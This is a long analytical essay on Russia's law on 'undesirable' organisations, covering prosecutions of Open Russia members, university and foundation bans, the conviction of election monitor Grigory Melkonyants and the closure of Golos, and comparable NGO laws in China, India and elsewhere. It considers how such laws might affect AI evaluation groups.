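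The largest group of cases came from a forum for independent local councillors in Moscow in March 2021. Shortly after it opened, police arrived, told the councillors to leave and detained them. Thirty-three of the applicants in Strasbourg were fined for taking part. A private individual had booked and paid for the hotel, but the Russian courts held that she had acted as a coordinator for the British organisation. Their evidence was a police officer's report on the organisation's social media accounts.

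Mikhail Iosilevich, a café owner, had even less to do with Open Russia. Prosecutors said he had let it use his café for a public discussion, but Human Rights Watch pointed out that another group had held the event. He was the first person jailed before trial in this kind of case. In May 2021 Open Russia dissolved itself and cancelled every membership to protect its members from prosecution. Days later the authorities stopped a departing plane to arrest Andrey Pivovarov, another activist they linked to the organisation.

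The European Court of Human Rights ruled for the people and groups convicted in these cases. It held that the law did not define "involvement" or what made an organisation undesirable, and that the applicants had done nothing illegal apart from their supposed link with a banned body. In the Open Russia cases, the Russian courts had not proved even that link. It was reasonable to suspect one, since Khodorkovsky had founded organisations in both Britain and Russia, but the courts had relied on the shared name, a web domain registered abroad and the British organisation's posts about the Russian movement's events.

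The court was most troubled by the convictions over old hyperlinks, saying that expecting people to foresee future designations was "an impossible and unreasonable burden". Its ruling on the designations themselves had addressed only the wording of the law, but it also held that the convictions were not "necessary in a democratic society", because the Russian courts had never considered what the posts or meetings were about. A link to an article on prison health would therefore have led to the same fine as a link to a call for violence.

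### Foundations and the people they fund

The first organisations on the register, such as the National Endowment for Democracy and two Open Society bodies, were mostly funders. Their designation stopped them from making grants inside Russia, and prosecutors later used their past and present grants as evidence against other organisations. Support from the endowment counted against both the Free Russia Foundation and the Society for the Freedom of Information, the latter of which had also taken money from Open Society. Both recipients were foreign organisations that could legally accept such grants in their own countries.

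Prosecutors also act against funders because of the people they support. They accused George Washington University of funding media outlets and individuals with foreign-agent status. In 2025 they designated the Zimin Foundation, a British-based charity set up by the exiled philanthropist Boris Zimin and his father. They said it gave "financial and informational support to extremists, terrorists and foreign agents", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Declares Zimin Foundation ‘Undesirable’*. The foundation had started a grant programme that February for Russian-language projects that had lost American funding, and it had made dozens of grants to journalists and academics.

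The Zimin family had already lost an earlier foundation, Dynasty, which Russia labelled a foreign agent in 2015. After the new designation, the Zimin Foundation said it would carry on working. It told its Russian partners to "carefully assess all risks", offered legal help to those who wanted to continue and promised to respect whatever they decided. But it could do little about the main risk to its partners, that any further cooperation could get them fined and then imprisoned.

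Past grants can also attract attention. In *Situation of human rights in the Russian Federation*, her report to the UN Human Rights Council, Katzarova (2025) writes that Volodin publicly demanded that the US Congress hand over a list of Russians who had received American grants, and said the list would go to the FSB. He also suggested that exiles who had taken money from the US Agency for International Development should confess and repent on Red Square. This was a politician's threat, not a legal procedure, but it gave anyone in Russia who had ever taken a foreign grant reason to worry.

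### Students and researchers at banned universities

Bard College, a liberal arts college in New York State, lost the most because it had a large programme in Russia. Hundreds of American and Russian students took part in its joint degree with Smolny College, part of St Petersburg State University. In 2021 Bard became the first university on the register. Its president, Leon Botstein, told The Moscow Times (*What Happens When Your University Is Banned in Russia?*, 2025) that an FSB investigation had begun "practically overnight, without warning". An American professor who helped run the exchange was detained by police on his way to work and deported. Bard now teaches Russian-speaking students online from Berlin and advises its Russian staff not to travel home. It still admits students from Russia, though very few apply.

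By early April 2026 Russia had designated at least 18 Western universities, educational alliances and programmes as undesirable, according to The Moscow Times' *‘Admission Is Now a One-Way Ticket’* (2026). Prosecutors accused Yale, which they banned in July 2025, of training opposition leaders and justifying sanctions. They gave no reason for banning Brigham Young University a month earlier. Andrei Lugovoy, a member of parliament and former KGB officer, said on television that Yale's ban was his idea. He has claimed that prosecutors designated one in six of the undesirable organisations at his request.

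These universities can mostly carry on as before. The consequences fall on Russians who study or work there, because a student counts as affiliated with a banned organisation. They face sentences of up to four years, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Designates Stanford University as ‘Undesirable’* (2026). The advocacy group Liberty Forward estimates that 2,000 to 3,000 Russians could be at legal risk for their ties to banned educational institutions. A Russian student at Yale who had left home five years earlier said, "I didn't know I was leaving [Russia] forever". A student at the Central European University said even sharing a call for applicants counted as distributing banned material.

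These accounts describe fear, and The Moscow Times did not report that any of the students had faced prosecution. Daniel Treisman, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thinks the law is meant to create fear and is deliberately vague. He overstated the penalty when he said that linking to a study by a Yale scholar could mean five years in prison. A first offence brings a fine, and repeated participation brings at most four years. But people who don't know exactly what the law prohibits will probably also avoid things it allows.

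The bans also end research collaborations. Russian universities may no longer carry out joint projects with Stanford, as Meduza's *Russia adds Stanford University to registry of ‘undesirable’ organizations* (2026) notes. Prosecutors decided to designate Stanford on 26 March 2026 without announcing it, and the university appeared on the register about two weeks later. Bans on smaller organisations may do more harm. On the day Russia listed the University of California, Berkeley, it also listed the Russian-American Science Association, a network of Russian-speaking scientists in the United States who work mainly in technological fields. Denis Vavaev of Liberty Forward called this "a bigger blow than Berkeley" for Russian science.

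How badly a ban hurts a foreign organisation depends on how much of its money, staff and audience is in the country that imposes it. Bard had much more to lose in Russia than Yale, with a campus partner and hundreds of students there, and it lost a whole programme. Human Rights Watch, which prosecutors designated undesirable in November 2025, said it would continue its work remotely. This limits the second premise. An AI evaluator with no ties to Russia could ignore a Russian ban almost completely, as long as its Russian colleagues were willing to stay abroad, but it could not ignore one in the country where the developers keep their models.

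### How many organisations and how many cases

The register grew slowly at first, then very fast. The counts in the table come from Human Rights Watch, the Strasbourg court, Pepeliaev Group, Katzarova and the EUAA.

| Date | Organisations on the register |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | 34 |
| 15 April 2024 | More than 150 |
| 18 July 2024 | 178 |
| 24 July 2025 | 245 |
| October 2025 | 269 |
| July 2026 | 367 |

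The list had reached 443 organisations by late November 2026. Russia had added about as many in 14 months as in the law's first nine years. Some recent additions are large and famous, but many are not. On 15 October 2026 the Justice Ministry listed a Dutch foundation called Window on Russia, a Georgian association and a Leipzig institute that studies Moldova, the state broadcaster reported (Tyulyubaeva, 2026, *Минюст России пополнил список нежелательных организаций*). The ministry added another 11 organisations on 30 October, according to Vedomosti's *Минюст пополнил список нежелательных организаций 11 объединениями* (2026).

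Prosecutions have also increased, from a low level. Piskarev said in 2024 that the authorities had opened 624 administrative cases since 2015 and that courts had convicted 11 people of the criminal offence. Katzarova, using data from the Russian monitoring group OVD-Info, counted at least 37 criminal convictions between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The rise is too large to be explained only by any difference in how the two sources count. One of those convicted, the election monitor Grigory Melkonyants, received five years in prison.

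Courts issued a record 178 fines in 2024, compared with around 150 in the previous two years combined, according to figures from the news site Mediazona quoted by the EUAA. The targets also changed. Before 2024, most fines were for involvement with religious organisations. In 2024 the largest group, 81 fines, concerned independent media. Most of these went to authors, editors and experts who had contributed to a banned outlet, but some went to readers who had reposted its articles.

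Several of the longest sentences are for people Russia can't reach. In April 2025 a court sentenced Kirill Martynov, editor-in-chief of Novaya Gazeta Europe, to six years in absentia. Galina Timchenko, who founded Meduza, received five years. Such sentences used to have little practical effect on people with no plans to return, which may be why parliament turned to emigrants' property and passports in 2026.

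The law lets the Prosecutor General cancel a designation with the Foreign Ministry's agreement, but Katzarova had found no case of this by 2023. Bard appealed against its designation and received no answer. Brigham Young University, which had not sent students to Russia since the Covid-19 pandemic, was reportedly considering an appeal too.

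## How the law was used against election monitors

Election observers check whether a vote follows the country's own rules and international standards. They visit polling stations and watch the count, but much of their work comes earlier, when officials decide who may stand and broadcasters decide whom to cover. Some observers are local citizens, like the volunteers trained by the Russian monitoring group Golos. Others come from abroad, often sent by international bodies or by networks of citizen groups. Russia has used its law on undesirable organisations against two such networks, and through one of them against Golos.

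Foreign observers need the host country's permission. In the Copenhagen Document of 1990, the states of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) agreed that international observers can improve an election. They committed to inviting observers from other member states and from "appropriate private institutions and organizations", according to *Russian Federation continues to violate international commitments in a worrying pattern* (2026), published by the OSCE's election-observation arm, the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR). The commitment is political, not a treaty obligation, so ODIHR can only protest when a government ignores it.

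Under the 2005 Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation, observer missions should be independent of political actors, publish their methods and be open about their funding. They should also follow the whole election process, not only election day, a requirement cited in InterPressNews' *EPDE calls on CEC to publish observer accreditation criteria*.

A government can keep foreign election observers out without a security law, simply by not inviting them. The United States did this for its 2026 midterms, after the OSCE had observed 12 American federal elections since 2002, and ODIHR (2026) complained about it that September. Russia's law is useful for cutting Russian citizens off from foreign monitors.

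### Bans on two foreign networks

The first network was the European Platform for Democratic Elections (EPDE), a Berlin-based alliance of citizen observer groups founded in 2012. Russia put it on the register on 13 March 2018, five days before a presidential election, together with its Lithuanian member, the International Elections Study Center, according to EPDE (2018). EPDE's head, Stefanie Schiffer, said in DW's *'Simply unacceptable'* (2018) that nobody had sent it a letter or told it which Russian law it had broken. EPDE had written to the Prosecutor General to find out.

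For Schiffer, the "central issue" was that Russians who worked with the platform could now be fined and then imprisoned. She wasn't much concerned about losing the right to hold events in Russia, since the platform had held few there. She also thought other countries would lose out, because Russian observers had developed new ways of detecting fraud. She expected Russia to withdraw the ban, but it was still in force in February 2026. That month TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted a senior member of parliament accusing the platform of obstructing foreign observation.

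Russia banned the second network, the European Network of Election Monitoring Organizations (ENEMO), on 27 September 2021, eight days after voting ended in an election to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. ENEMO is based in Montenegro, has some American funding and links monitors from 18 countries in central and eastern Europe. Prosecutors gave the usual reason, a threat to the constitutional order and security, according to TASS's *Russia brands European Network of Election Monitoring Organizations as undesirable*. A parliamentary commission had been slightly more specific when it proposed 20 organisations for designation, including ENEMO, saying they "imposed certain preferences on the Russian people" before the September vote, according to OVD-Info's *International non-governmental organization “European Network of Election Monitoring Organizations”*.

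It is hard to see how ENEMO could have done that. It had never observed a Russian election or published a mission report in Russian, according to EPDE's *Ongoing harassment against independent election observation* (2021). It did recruit Russians for its missions to other countries, and Golos had been a member. A government worried about foreign money in politics might object to those contacts, but the prosecutors didn't mention them in their public statement.

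The Justice Ministry had labelled Golos a foreign agent a month before the vote. Two days after the ban on ENEMO, it also labelled 20 Golos coordinators and council members foreign agents as individuals. Golos had to apply to leave ENEMO. In a statement that October, Golos (2021) called the ban an attempt to limit its contacts with international observers.

### The case against Grigory Melkonyants

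Golos had monitored Russian elections since 2000. It trained observers, ran a hotline and kept an online "map of violations". It angered the authorities by publicising evidence of fraud in the 2011 Duma election, which led to large protests. In 2013 it was among the first groups labelled a foreign agent. But its experts also sat on advisory groups of the Central Election Commission, which runs Russian elections.

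On 17 August 2023 security forces raided the homes of Golos coordinators around the country and arrested its co-chair, Grigory Melkonyants. Only he faced criminal charges. JURIST's *UN expert calls for release of incarcerated Russia election monitor* notes that regional elections were a month away, and that two days earlier Golos had released a programme questioning the legal force of the vote in annexed parts of Ukraine.

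Investigators charged Melkonyants with organising the activities of an undesirable organisation. Russia had never designated Golos as undesirable, so they had to connect him to ENEMO, which it had designated. They claimed Golos was "practically a structural division" of ENEMO and that Melkonyants had acted in the interests of "unfriendly foreign states", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Tries Independent Election Monitor Co-Chair* (2024). Their evidence included a transcript of a speech he had given at a round table hosted by the Central Election Commission. In his final statement, which appears in Mediazona's *To joy* (2025), Melkonyants said investigators wanted to make the commission's meeting room a crime scene for the first time in the country's history.

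The first of the defence's two main answers was that the registered association called Golos, which had belonged to ENEMO, no longer existed when Russia banned ENEMO. Accounts differ on when a court dissolved the association, but both dates given are before the ban. The Moscow Times' *Russia Brands Independent Monitor Foreign Agent Ahead of Election* (2021) puts the dissolution three years after the 2013 label, while Melkonyants's colleagues, in Caucasian Knot's *The appellate court upheld the sentence of Grigory Melkonyants* (2025), give 2020. Melkonyants led its successor, an unregistered movement also called Golos, which his lawyers said had never been part of ENEMO.

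Second, the defence argued that ENEMO had never observed an election in Russia, so there was nothing for him to organise. The Justice Ministry supported this argument by confirming in writing that ENEMO had no structural units in the country and that Golos was not on the list of undesirable organisations. The ministry had also entered the two in separate registers, ENEMO as an undesirable organisation and Golos as a foreign agent.

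The defence was weakest on membership. ENEMO's executive director told the court in a letter that Golos had never been a member, according to sakharov.fr's *The Moscow City Court has upheld the conviction of Grigory Melkonyants* (2025). But Golos wrote in October 2021 that it "was a member", and EPDE wrote that Golos had suspended its membership because of the ban. In 2023, ENEMO said only that Golos had not belonged for a "significant amount of time". Perhaps the letter referred to the Golos movement and not to the old association. Even so, a judge had some reason to doubt that Golos and ENEMO had no ties before September 2021.

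That doubt does little to help the prosecution's case. A member of a monitoring network is not a branch of it, just as Austria's football association belongs to FIFA without being one of its departments. Past membership wasn't a crime, so prosecutors needed to show that Melkonyants had organised ENEMO's work after the ban, and Golos says it had no dealings with the network by then. The defence also complained on appeal that the court had counted things he did before ENEMO was designated. Katzarova, the UN's rapporteur on Russia, criticised the court for relying on outdated website data and ignoring the timeline.

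On 14 May 2025 the Basmanny District Court in Moscow sentenced Melkonyants to five years in a penal colony and barred him from public activity for nine years after his release. Prosecutors had asked for six years, the maximum. In The Insider's *A harsh sentence for an innocent man*, Melkonyants quotes the written verdict as calling Golos a structural subdivision "or" a partner of ENEMO, and as saying that American and European organisations "allegedly" supported both. If he quotes it correctly, the court convicted him without deciding what the relationship was. A partner of a banned organisation might be guilty of taking part in its activities, but that is a lesser offence and would still require a specific activity.

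The Moscow City Court upheld Melkonyants's sentence in December 2025, with one correction. The verdict had called him Ognev, the name of a man whose case the trial judge had heard a year earlier. When Melkonyants, attending by video, remarked that the verdict had been changed after all, the court cut his connection. Memorial's *Melkonyants Grigory Arkadyevich* lists him as serving his sentence in a penal colony in the Lipetsk region.

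The Kremlin says it does not comment on individual cases but that Russia must uphold its laws and protect itself against subversion, according to Reuters' *Russia jails head of independent election watchdog for five years* (2025). That might justify some trials, but Golos said that prosecutors had neither presented evidence of unlawful activity by the group nor even suggested that its work had harmed Russia or its citizens.

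### How a ban on a foreign network closed a Russian one

Prosecutors could not designate Golos as undesirable, because the law covers only foreign and international organisations. Golos kept operating for almost four years while listed as a foreign agent. On the day of the verdict, its other co-chair, Stanislav Andreichuk, told Reuters that "we're still doing what we do".

The written verdict changed this because, as Golos understood it, the court had equated the movement with ENEMO. Anyone who had volunteered for Golos could then be charged with taking part in a banned organisation's activities, and Golos thought the danger extended to people who had only asked it for legal advice. On 8 July 2025 it announced that it was closing, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian voter rights organisation Golos to shut its doors* (2025). It dissolved its regional branches, shut down the map of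 violations and told supporters in Russia to delete any Golos material they had ever shared. It said it was acting under Article 284.1 of the Criminal Code, which exempts people who voluntarily stop taking part from criminal liability.

The state got rid of Golos by banning ENEMO, a network in Montenegro, and convicting one Russian. No prosecutor had designated Golos itself, and no court had ordered it to close. The ban had little effect on ENEMO, which did no work in Russia, but it gave prosecutors a crime to charge a Russian with. The conviction depended on a court accepting, without insisting on proof, that Golos and ENEMO were the same organisation.

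It is less clear whether the authorities planned it that way in 2021. They waited nearly two years between banning ENEMO and arresting Melkonyants, and he told the court that officials had passed the file from one authority to another because nobody wanted to open a case. Eight investigators worked on it. Golos believed the arrest was meant to silence it, and that may well be right, but officials may have thought of using the ban this way only later.

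### Who observed the 2026 Duma election

Russia still invited foreign election observers after driving out its critics. By early July, it had sent invitations for the Duma election of 18 to 20 September 2026 to 103 countries and 12 international organisations, and 43 of the recipients had responded positively, according to state broadcaster RT's *Россия направила в 103 страны приглашения для наблюдения за выборами в Госдуму* (2026). IPA CIS's *Preparations Begin for International Observation of Russia’s Parliamentary Elections* (2026) reports that the speaker of the upper house also sent invitations to the parliaments of the BRICS countries and of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, and to the assembly of Russia's military alliance.

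On the first day of voting, Ella Pamfilova, who chairs the Central Election Commission, announced a record 1,126 international observers and experts from 133 countries, up from 1,115 from 129 countries at the 2024 presidential election, according to RT's *На выборах в Госдуму будут работать 1126 наблюдателей из 133 стран* (2026). Her figure doesn't separate observers from experts, or those who followed the campaign from those who came only for the voting weekend.

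Russia did not invite the OSCE. ODIHR had tried for weeks to arrange its usual preparatory visit and got no substantive answer. This was the third nationwide election in a row that the OSCE could not observe. Russia did not invite it in 2024 either, and ODIHR's *No OSCE observers for Russian parliamentary elections following major limitations* (2021) explains that it stayed away in 2021 because the authorities had restricted its mission. Russia therefore kept out the most important foreign mission by controlling invitations rather than by using the law on undesirable organisations, which it used against non-governmental networks and their Russian partners.

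According to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper, Pamfilova responded to the OSCE by saying that ODIHR drafts its reports before its experts reach any polling station, decides in advance that the main findings will be negative, and ignores experts who saw that everything was fine. Ignoring favourable evidence would be a serious fault, but she gave no example. Observers should also have findings before polling day, because if officials remove opposition candidates from the ballot in August, an orderly vote in September does not restore them.

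In 2026, Yabloko, a small liberal party, was the only party on the federal ballot that openly opposed the war in Ukraine. Public interest in it surged after the election commission registered it, and on 10 August the Supreme Court struck off its list of candidates. A week later, a court sentenced the party's deputy chair, Lev Shlosberg, to 11 years in prison. Russian Election Monitor's *Statement on the Russian election 2026* (2026) describes these events and concludes that the authorities had underestimated anti-war feeling.

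According to the same statement, parties nominated 27% fewer lists than in 2021, 25% fewer candidates ran in single-member districts, and the number of self-nominated candidates fell by more than half. An online map of violations had collected about 217 reports of coercion and abuse of office, many about universities and state employers pressing people to vote. Such reports show that coercion happened, but not how common it was. Russian Election Monitor is also a party to the dispute, because Russia has designated it undesirable (TASS, 2025). But the numbers of lists and candidates and the ruling against Yabloko are on the public record.

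Pamfilova said that 381,300 Russian observers had registered. But according to ODIHR, recent changes to the law had restricted the right of candidates and parties to appoint representatives at polling stations. The largest independent observer network had closed a year earlier. Officials portrayed the remaining independent observation as a foreign plot. The Kyiv Independent's *Fact check* reports that foreign minister Sergey Lavrov claimed the EU was training "secret" monitors for the vote.

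### Friendlier observers

Since 2017, EPDE has documented what it calls "fake observation", in which hand-picked foreigners make short visits, follow no published method and then praise the vote on camera. EPDE's *Russia Single Voting Day 2024 Undermining Institutions* (2025) describes how the Central Election Commission brought officials from foreign election commissions to Moscow and St Petersburg for the local elections of September 2024. Such guests are useful because their titles make their remarks sound like professional opinions, and state media can present those remarks as the views of their institutions.

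EPDE's *When Election Officials Become Fake Observers* (2026) is more careful about individuals than the word "fake" suggests. It says that a person's being on EPDE's list does not prove that their institution approved the visit or shared their opinion, and that EPDE often can't establish who paid. EPDE is an observer network that Russia banned, so it has an obvious interest in the matter. It also has to rely partly on other observers' judgement that an election was flawed, which a Russian official would dispute.

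Russia has begun to make these arrangements permanent. In January 2026 the ruling party, United Russia, announced that it would build a "network of professional international observers" through agreements with friendly parties abroad. Andrey Klimov, a senior party official, said an agreement with the Serbian People's Party was nearly ready. EPDE's *Putin’s Party to Institutionalize Fake Election Observation Ahead of 2026 Duma “Elections”* (2026) objects that a network run by a party competing in the election can't meet the 2005 declaration's requirement of independence from political actors. That objection holds whatever one thinks of EPDE. Russian Election Monitor's *Kremlin’s new fake electoral observation ecosystem* reports that an international association of electoral experts was launched in Moscow in April.

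One reason a government might act against election monitors is that serious observers can reduce its vote. Susan Hyde, in *The Observer Effect in International Politics* (2007), studied Armenia's 2003 presential election, where the OSCE had assigned observers to polling stations almost at random, so observed and unobserved stations should have had similar results. The incumbent's share was about six percentage points lower at observed stations in the first round and about two points lower in the second. Hyde attributes the gap to fraud that officials did not dare commit in front of foreigners. Officials may have moved some of that fraud to other stations, in which case the gap overstates how much the observers prevented.

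*Field experiment estimate of electoral fraud in Russian parliamentary elections* (2013), by Enikolopov, Korovkin, Petrova and colleagues, describes an experiment that randomly assigned independent citizen observers to 156 of Moscow's 3,164 polling stations in the December 2011 Duma election. United Russia's official result was 47% across the city but about 36% at the observed stations. Golos did not run the experiment, but the result suggests what a government in Russia's position stood to gain from having no independent observers.

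Few governments refuse all election observers, though that would be the simplest course. Hyde explains in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011) that once most countries invited observers, a refusal looked like an admission of cheating, so even leaders who meant to cheat began to invite them, hoping not to be caught. Governments can reduce that risk by choosing lenient observers. Judith Kelley, who compiled data on more than 600 observation missions between 1975 and 2004, argued in *The More the Merrier?* (2009) that the growing number of monitoring organisations lets governments seek out the less critical ones and use their verdicts to counter the others.

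Kelley also found that monitors who are not friends of autocrats can be lenient too. In *D-Minus Elections* (2009) she analysed why monitors endorse elections that their own reports describe as badly flawed. Their member states' interests influenced the verdict, as did a wish to avoid setting off violence or to encourage a country that seemed to be improving. This gives some support to Pamfilova's complaint that politics affects observers' reports, though the bias Kelley describes mostly helps the host government. *Zombies Ahead* (2024), by Bush, Cottiero and Prather, examines why low-quality monitoring has become more common.

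Russia fits this research only in part. Since 2021 it has shown that it can withstand the consequences of keeping the OSCE away, which Hyde's reluctant hosts tried to avoid. Yet it still invites hundreds of foreigners to observe its elections and announces a record when more of them come. According to EPDE, the Central Election Commission invited its guests in 2024 to make the winners look legitimate to Russian voters and audiences abroad. The visitors may persuade few foreign governments that already distrust Russian elections. At home, it is enough for voters to hear only the visitors' verdict, which is easier to arrange now that sharing an old Golos report could lead to prosecution.

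## Similar powers in other states

The third premise of the argument about AI is that other states have copied Russia's law or hold powers with the same effect. Governments do copy each other's restrictions on nonprofits, but there is little evidence that any of them copied Russia's outright ban. Powers that could have part of that effect are more common, and China and the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, both have some.

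### Do governments copy each other?

Many states tightened their rules on nonprofits in the 1990s and 2000s, perhaps because they copied one another or had similar worries. *Illiberal Norm Diffusion* (Glasius, Schalk and de Lange, 2020) tests both explanations with data on 96 countries from 1992 to 2016. It covers eleven kinds of restriction, including burdensome registration, government approval for foreign funding and bans on political activity. Governments reacting to danger should have passed more restrictions after large protests in nearby countries, while governments imitating each other should have passed more after nearby countries did.

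The data mostly supported the idea that governments imitate their neighbours. Protests in the region had no significant effect, but for each additional restriction that the other countries in a region had on average, a country's own expected total doubled a year later. With neighbours defined as all states within 950 km, the expected total rose by half. Governments also tended to choose the same kinds of restriction as their neighbours, most clearly special registration rules for NGOs with foreign funding. The pattern was less consistent for two other restrictions.

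This correlation could have other causes. The model controls for regime type, growth in the number of NGOs and events that affected every country in the same year, but not for every lasting similarity within a region. Lawmakers in countries with the same colonial or Soviet legal history might therefore seem to have copied each other's laws when they had written similar ones independently.

The researchers read 26 laws from the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa and found that 20 had provisions closely resembling another state's. Bahrain in 1989 and Oman in 2000 both banned associations from taking foreign money and required them to get permission to join a foreign body or send money abroad. Both also made an exception for sending books and leaflets, which two drafters were unlikely to think of separately. Qatar, Dubai and the United Arab Emirates later adopted the same combination. Egypt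 and Yemen each used five consecutive articles to describe how a foreign organisation gets permission to work, with the same deadlines of 15 and 60 days for officials. Yemen's law came into force first, but Egypt's parliament had approved an almost identical version of the Egyptian law in 1999, before a court rejected it on procedural grounds, so governments can apparently copy a law that is not yet in force.

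There is strong evidence that states copied each other's restrictions, but not that they copied Russia's. They copied parts of laws rather than whole ones, mainly from their neighbours. Brazil, Russia, India and China adopted restrictions later than many smaller states. *The Offensive Against Global Civil Society*, a book chapter on the same trend, also advises looking beyond the intentions of China or Russia.

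The 2020 study also has no category for banning a named foreign organisation and punishing the people who work with it. Its data end only a year after Russia created that power, and its comparison of texts leaves out the former Soviet states, where copies of Russian laws seem most likely.

*The Assault on Civil Society* (Chaudhry, 2022) examines when governments use laws against NGOs and when they use violence, with data on almost every country from 1990 to 2013. Governments were more likely to restrict NGOs' foreign funding and political activity as parliamentary elections became more competitive, and more likely to use violence as protests increased. Chaudhry argues that laws take time to pass but look like ordinary regulation, so they are better suited to a slow threat such as losing an election. Governments were also more likely to adopt these restrictions if more of their neighbours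 had them, which she attributes to learning or emulation.

Her result and the one from 2020 support each other less than they seem to, because both datasets rely heavily on reports by the same organisations, including ICNL, and because she cites the comparison of Middle Eastern and African texts as evidence for her interpretation.

The third major study, *Hands Off My Regime!* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, 2016), attributes the laws to domestic politics. It found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries had restricted foreign aid to NGOs in the previous two decades. Countries that received more foreign aid were more likely to pass such a law, and the risk was higher still after a competitive election. The paper argues that governments see aid to NGOs as help for their opponents and restrict it once they have won an election.

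Chaudhry instead found that states dependent on aid were less likely to restrict foreign funding of NGOs. The two studies cover different countries and measure aid differently, which may explain the disagreement. A government could also fear the effects of foreign money at home but be unable to manage without it. *Contentions over World Culture* reports limits on foreign funding in more than 60 countries and argues that both global cultural change and threats to particular governments contributed to them.

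Together, the studies suggest that governments restrict NGOs for domestic political reasons, using methods learned from their neighbours. Their data all end by 2016, so they can't show whether other governments copied Russia's ban. In OpenGlobalRights' *What drives the crackdown on NGOs, and how can it be stopped?*, Dupuy, Ron and Prakash report that the risk of a crackdown was 12–15% lower in countries with about three times the average number of registered international NGOs. They think large numbers make it easier to lobby. There are too few AI evaluators to have that protection in any country.

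### Foreign-agent laws and outright bans

Foreign-agent laws have spread much more visibly than bans. According to Chaudhry, Kyrgyzstan's parliament defeated a bill similar to Russia's in 2016, when members said the country needed foreign money for healthcare, education and farming. But in April 2024 the president signed a law on "foreign representatives" that critics called a close copy of the Russian one.

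Georgia shows that a law's wording can be misleading about its origins. In May 2024 its parliament required NGOs and media with more than 20% of their income from abroad to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power". Protesters called this "the Russian law". A year later the ruling party passed a second law, with prison terms of up to five years, and presented it as a translation of the American Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. The second law's text closely resembles the American act, but Georgia did not adopt the exemptions and court decisions that have built up around that act. Russia had also cited the American act in defence of its own foreign-agent law.

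The closest equivalent to Russia's ban is in China's law on overseas NGOs, adopted in April 2016 and in force since January 2017. Article 48 lets the Ministry of Public Security list organisations as "unwelcome", which bars them from opening an office or running temporary activities in mainland China. Both the name and the effect are similar to Russia's. However, China published a draft of the law in early May 2015, a few weeks before Russia created its power, so the law as a whole can't have begun as a copy. The drafters could have borrowed the idea of a list later, but no official has said so.

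Lang, a political scientist at Goethe University Frankfurt, examines the law using both theories of how norms spread between states and China's own policy debates. Both may be relevant, since China had its own reasons to want control over foreign NGOs and had watched the same colour revolutions as Russia.

Russian law has also come to resemble China's. In August 2023, according to ICNL, Russia made it an offence to take part in the activities of foreign NGOs that have not registered with its Justice Ministry. A first offence brings a fine, and a repeat can bring two years in prison. China already required foreign NGOs to register before any activity, but this similarity is no more proof of copying than the similarity between the two lists.

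### Control over foreign money

INCLUDE, a policy research platform, notes that governments usually defend restrictions on NGOs as protecting sovereignty or making organisations more transparent and accountable. Chaudhry and Heiss (2021) name India, Hungary, China and Russia among the states that have banned foreign funds, limited their use in politics or routed them through state banks. These methods differ in how much discretion they give officials, as the table shows.

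| Law or bill | Ground | Who decides | Effect on funding | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: undesirable-organisation law (2015) | Threat to the constitutional order, defence or state security | Prosecutor General, with the Foreign Ministry's agreement | Bans all transactions; donating is a crime | Only after the ban; no successful challenge by 2023 |
| China: overseas NGO law (in force 2017) | Harm to national unity, security or interests; political activity | Police, and an official sponsor for each office | Chinese groups may take money only from overseas NGOs that have registered or filed their activities | The law sets out no appeal to a court |
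| India: Foreign Contribution Regulation Act (2010) | Harm to the public interest, sovereignty, security, economic interests or elections, among others | Home Ministry | Recipients need registration or prior permission | High courts and the Supreme Court hear challenges |
| Georgia: law on grants (as amended in 2025) | None set out for refusing a grant | Government | Foreign grants need the government's consent | Recipients can appeal against fines |
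| Hungary: transparency bill (2025) | Threat to sovereignty through foreign-funded influence on public life | Government, on a proposal from its Sovereignty Protection Office | Listed groups would need official approval for foreign money | Rights groups said there was no effective appeal |

China requires foreign organisations to get official agreement before they start work, whereas Russia let them work until prosecutors banned them, though the 2023 offence has narrowed that freedom. To open an office in China, a foreign organisation must find an official body willing to sponsor it and then register with the police. To run a single project without an office, it needs a Chinese partner and must notify the police in advance. China could therefore keep out a foreign AI safety group without designating it or giving a reason, if no official body agreed to sponsor it.

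The penalties under China's foreign NGO law are lighter than Russia's. Police can detain the people responsible for unauthorised activities for up to ten days, and can also punish Chinese partners who knew that an organisation had not registered. Subversion and leaking state secrets fall under the criminal law, which carries much longer sentences. The NGO law applies to activities in mainland China, and has no equivalent of Russia's rule against citizens taking part in a banned organisation's activities abroad, such as a seminar in Berlin.

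Article 53 of China's foreign NGO law makes an exception for exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, and between research institutes in natural science and engineering, which follow separate rules. The exception would probably cover a joint project on testing AI models by two computer science departments, but almost certainly not a foreign nonprofit that campaigned for a pause in AI development.

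India's law is much older than Russia's, so it can't be a copy. Parliament passed the first version in 1976, under Indira Gandhi. Chaudhry traces it to the activities of Citizens for Democracy, a group that had campaigned against the government and trained opposition parties, and to Cold War fears of foreign interference. One of her interviewees insisted that these fears were "not merely a smokescreen". The 2010 version made registration renewable at the state's discretion and limited how much foreign money an NGO could spend on administration. Chaudhry connects it partly to the rise of the Aam Aadmi Party, which grew out of an NGO. The party was founded in 2012, so its rise may help explain how officials used the law but not why parliament passed it.

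The Indian government mostly uses the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act against Indian recipients, but it can also require a foreign donor to get permission for each payment. In 2017 Compassion International, a US Christian charity, closed its operations in India after the Home Ministry imposed this requirement on it. In January 2024 the ministry cancelled the registration of the Centre for Policy Research, a leading Delhi think tank, partly because it considered the centre's publications to be current affairs content, which the act does not allow foreign money to fund. The ministry could object to an AI evaluator's reports on the same grounds.

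The Indian courts take these cases seriously, but their rulings have been mixed. In 2020 the Supreme Court narrowed a rule that had let officials treat groups as political merely because they supported protests. Two years later it upheld much stricter amendments and held that nobody has a right to receive foreign donations. An Indian organisation that loses its foreign funding can still work with money from India, whereas a Russian who kept working with a banned foundation would risk prison wherever the money came from.

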